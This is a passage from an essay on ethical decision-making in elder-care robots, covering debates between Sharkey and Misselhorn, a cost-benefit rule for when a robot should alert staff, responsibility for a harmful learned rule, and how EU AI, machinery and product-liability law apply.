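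Other critics whom Sharkey cites hold instead that a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can reconsider them and reprogram itself to do better. Misselhorn, however, argues that a robot able to question its own moral decisions would put its user at serious risk. For a machine that handles medicines, Misselhorn's caution seems wiser. Hal's arrangement with Robin may be a middle way, because the robot's rules can change but a human reconsiders them.

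### Would safe design be enough?

A related objection is that robots need good safety engineering and that "ethics" adds nothing useful. Sharkey raises it about an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues that used robots to stand in for people. Another robot predicted where they were heading and blocked their way to a hole. Winfield's team called this robot "minimally ethical". Sharkey thinks the work is better described as addressing safety, and worries that words like "ethical" lead people to credit machines with abilities they don't have.

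Safe design accounts for much of what makes a care robot good. A robot can limit the force of its arm or refuse to dispense a second dose without ethical software. Good design can also remove a dilemma, as when a pill dispenser shows whether someone has taken their tablet.

But safety alone doesn't determine what a care robot should do when a woman who understands the risk declines her heart drug, because her choice matters too and no safety measure specifies how much. Nor does it determine whom to help first. When two robots headed for the hole at once, Winfield's rescuer sometimes switched back and forth between them because nobody had given it a way to choose. A care robot has the same problem when two residents call out at once.

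Even a simple care robot acts on ethical decisions made by its designer. Suppose a robot reminds a woman to take a pill at 8:00, 8:10 and 8:20, and then messages her daughter. This policy involves no learning or duty scores, but whoever wrote it decided that three requests aren't too many, that a vitamin deserves as much persistence as a heart drug, that the daughter may know, and that the mother's reasons for refusing make no difference. A policy of never telling anyone would also involve ethical decisions. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call this kind of built-in ethics operational morality. Misselhorn's example is a child safety lock, whose sensitivity to ethics comes entirely from the people who design and use it.

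So a fixed policy still involves ethical choices. This doesn't show that the robot should make any, because Sharkey can agree that designers make them and insist that they take responsibility for them. A fixed policy is also easy for a family to read and change, and it may work perfectly well for one person who takes one tablet a day. The case for a more flexible robot depends on how badly one policy would serve people in different situations.

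### When nobody is watching

Misselhorn argues that care robots will need some capacity for moral decisions. People want autonomous robots because there are too few caregivers, and these robots will face morally difficult situations. If a human controlled them throughout, they would lose the advantages of autonomy, so they must regulate their own behaviour to some extent.

Misselhorn calls the capacity care robots need "functional" moral agency. The robot processes information about what is at stake and acts on it, but it has no consciousness or free will and can't reflect on its reasons. She agrees with Sharkey that this falls well short of human moral agency.

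The argument is strongest for somebody who lives alone. Suppose a frail but clear-headed woman refuses her medication at nine in the evening, and no carer will come until morning. Whatever the robot does, including nothing, affects her, and nobody else is there to choose. The argument is weaker in a care home with a nurse down the corridor, because the robot could refer every doubtful refusal to the nurse and still save staff from giving routine reminders. The home therefore doesn't have to choose between constant control of the robot and none.

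Sharkey could also reply that people shouldn't leave a robot alone with somebody who may need a moral decision. But under that policy, the woman might get no reminders at all or have to move into a care home, and Sharkey accepts that robots can offer people things they would otherwise go without. The remaining question is whether people can trust an otherwise useful robot with an occasional refusal. They probably can if the woman has agreed in advance to what the robot will do and its options are mild.

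In practice the two sides are fairly close. Misselhorn doesn't want robots to replace human caregivers in general, and she would keep robots that learn morality purely from examples in tightly controlled laboratories, because their behaviour is hard to predict. The Andersons would keep machines out of areas where ethicists disagree. All of them could accept a robot that hands hard cases to a person, but they would still disagree about whether it can recognise one and what it may do while it waits for help.

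### When should the robot ask?

It is tempting to have the robot ask whenever it is unsure. But being unsure about a vitamin matters little, while a small chance of being wrong about insulin matters a lot. A better rule compares what an alert could achieve with what it costs:

```
alert if   p × q × H > C
```

*p* is the chance that the robot's own choice would be wrong, *q* is the chance that somebody answers in time, and *H* is the harm that person could prevent. *C* is the burden of the alert, including staff time, lost privacy and delays for other residents.

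Suppose *C* is 5 and somebody answers 90% of alerts in time (all numbers here are invented). If a patient refuses a vitamin, the robot has a 30% chance of being wrong but the harm is only 1, so the left side is 0.27 and the robot shouldn't alert anyone. If a patient refuses insulin, the chance of being wrong is 5% but the harm is 1,000, so the left side is 45 and the robot should alert someone even though it is fairly confident.

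The formula makes the decision clearer, but the decision is still an ethical one because someone has to set *H* and *C*, including the weight given to a resident's privacy. The robot also has to estimate *p*, and its estimate will be too low whenever it mistakes a confused refusal for a calm one.

### What if nobody answers?

Suppose a night shift is so busy that only 20% of alerts get an answer in time. The left side for insulin falls to 10, so the robot still sends the alert, but probably nobody will answer in time. A home therefore needs to decide what the robot should do when nobody answers, as well as when it should ask for help.

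If the resident refuses a painkiller, the robot can record the refusal, tell her that it hasn't reached anyone, and leave her alone until morning unless she wants help. If she refuses insulin, it should stay with her while it tries the nurse again, then a second person, then the emergency services. Somebody has to decide in advance how long it waits at each step, because escalation hands the decision to a human only if someone responds. If nobody does, a robot that just keeps waiting has in effect accepted the refusal, and one that keeps offering the insulin while it waits has chosen to try to persuade her.

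Misselhorn suggests that a robot should monitor itself, report regularly on whether it is working properly, and switch itself off if there is a serious safety problem. Its reports should cover the connection that carries its alerts, so that people learn of a fault before an emergency. Switching off can endanger someone who relies on the robot's reminders, so the robot should warn that person and a carer first.

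### What asking costs

Few studies report how often care robots call for help, so it is hard to estimate how much staff time the calls take. Suppose a robot gives each of a home's 40 residents three reminders a day. If residents refuse one reminder in ten and the robot reports every refusal, staff get 12 alerts a day, which take an hour at five minutes each. Staff may be able to spare an hour, but a nurse who has answered 11 needless alerts may be slow to answer one that matters.

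Every alert also reduces the resident's privacy, but the robot can limit the loss by revealing less. A message such as "Please visit room 12 within the hour" may be enough to bring a nurse, without showing the name of a drug on a phone that other people can see.

### Who answers for a learned rule?

Suppose a care home buys a robot that learns from its staff. A nurse labels 20 refusals according to whether the robot should accept them, and in all the ones she marks as acceptable, the resident spoke calmly. The robot learns to accept calm refusals. One evening a resident with dementia says calmly that he has already taken his seizure tablet. The robot records this and leaves, and he has a seizure during the night.

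Blaming the robot would achieve nothing. Sharkey endorses an argument by Deborah Johnson, who compares computers to landmines. Nobody decides to set off a mine when someone steps on it, but people designed it and put it there. Even if the mine assessed its surroundings before exploding, people would have developed the rules for the assessment.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in 2004. Nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible for what it does. In this case, though, several people could have prevented the injury.

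The nurse gave honest verdicts on the cases she was shown. She would be at fault if she had been careless, but hardly for a general rule that nobody showed her. The manufacturer chose which facts the robot could learn from, and left out whether the tablet was still in the dispenser. It also decided whether anyone would see the rule before the robot used it. The care home chose the teacher, put the robot to work with people who have dementia, and decided who would check its records. The man chose none of this. A woman who trains her own robot can accept some risks to herself, but not a defect that nobody told her about.

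The manufacturer and the home therefore seem to bear most of the responsibility. They could reduce the risk by not letting a robot use a new rule until a named person has read it and tested it on cases the robot hasn't seen. This is feasible for rules as short as Hal's. Nobody at the home can read a language model in this way, so its manufacturer should bear more of the responsibility for testing it.

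### What EU law requires of the robot

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI systems that it classes as "high-risk". Most care homes and manufacturers still have time before these apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared.

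A robot that moves around a home will usually count as machinery, which the Omnibus removed from most of the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), that reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027. It already requires that a machine designed to learn stay within its defined task, and that people can correct it at any time.

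The new requirements will cover a robot's decision software only if that software counts as high-risk, which depends partly on whether it is a "safety component". Under the Omnibus, AI that serves only convenience or user assistance, with no bearing on safety, isn't one. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. Software that chooses a robot's small talk therefore falls outside the definition. Software that decides whether to tell a nurse about missed insulin probably falls inside it, even if the manufacturer markets it as a convenience. (The product must also be of a kind that needs assessment by an outside body.)

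Machinery law is about health and safety, so it may do little for a resident whose robot is physically safe but pesters her. A robot that counts as a medical device stays under the AI Act directly. But a manufacturer that puts the first unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless the design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether learning a new rule from a nurse would count as such a change.

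ISO 13482, the 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots, covers robots that do chores, support people's movements or carry people, but not medical devices. Most of it concerns physical hazards such as collisions. It also requires designers to make sure that a robot's wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk of harm, which they can do by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting their effects. For a missed seizure tablet, this could mean checking the dispenser or having a nurse read the robot's record the same evening. The standard gives no guidance on how to weigh a resident's safety against her wishes.

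### Who pays for the harm?

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless, and it treats software as a product. When a court decides whether a robot was defective, it must consider the robot's ability to keep learning after sale and the needs of the people it was meant for. The manufacturer of the robot that accepted calm refusals couldn't escape liability just because the robot learned that rule after it was sold. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date recently corrected in the official text (Baird, 2026). Robots already in use remain under rules from 1985.

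The injured man would still have to prove his case, but a court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It could also presume a defect if the technology made proof excessively difficult and a defect was likely. A care home could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot outside the original manufacturer's control. Labelling cases as the manual instructs probably wouldn't be a substantial modification, but rewriting the robot's software might be.

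Each member state has to put the directive into national law, and many are late. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished less than four months before the deadline, and twelve others had drafts. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Austria published a draft only on 23 October and that the government had not submitted a bill when consultation closed in November.

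If the care home was careless, for example by not reading the robot's records, the man would generally have to sue the home under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

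The product liability directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A woman whose robot nagged her for months without making her ill could not claim under it. If the robot told her daughter about her tablets without permission, she would have to rely on data protection law instead. A manufacturer that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has more to fear from a robot that accepts refusals too readily than from one that is too persistent, and may design its robots to press people and report on them more than they would like.
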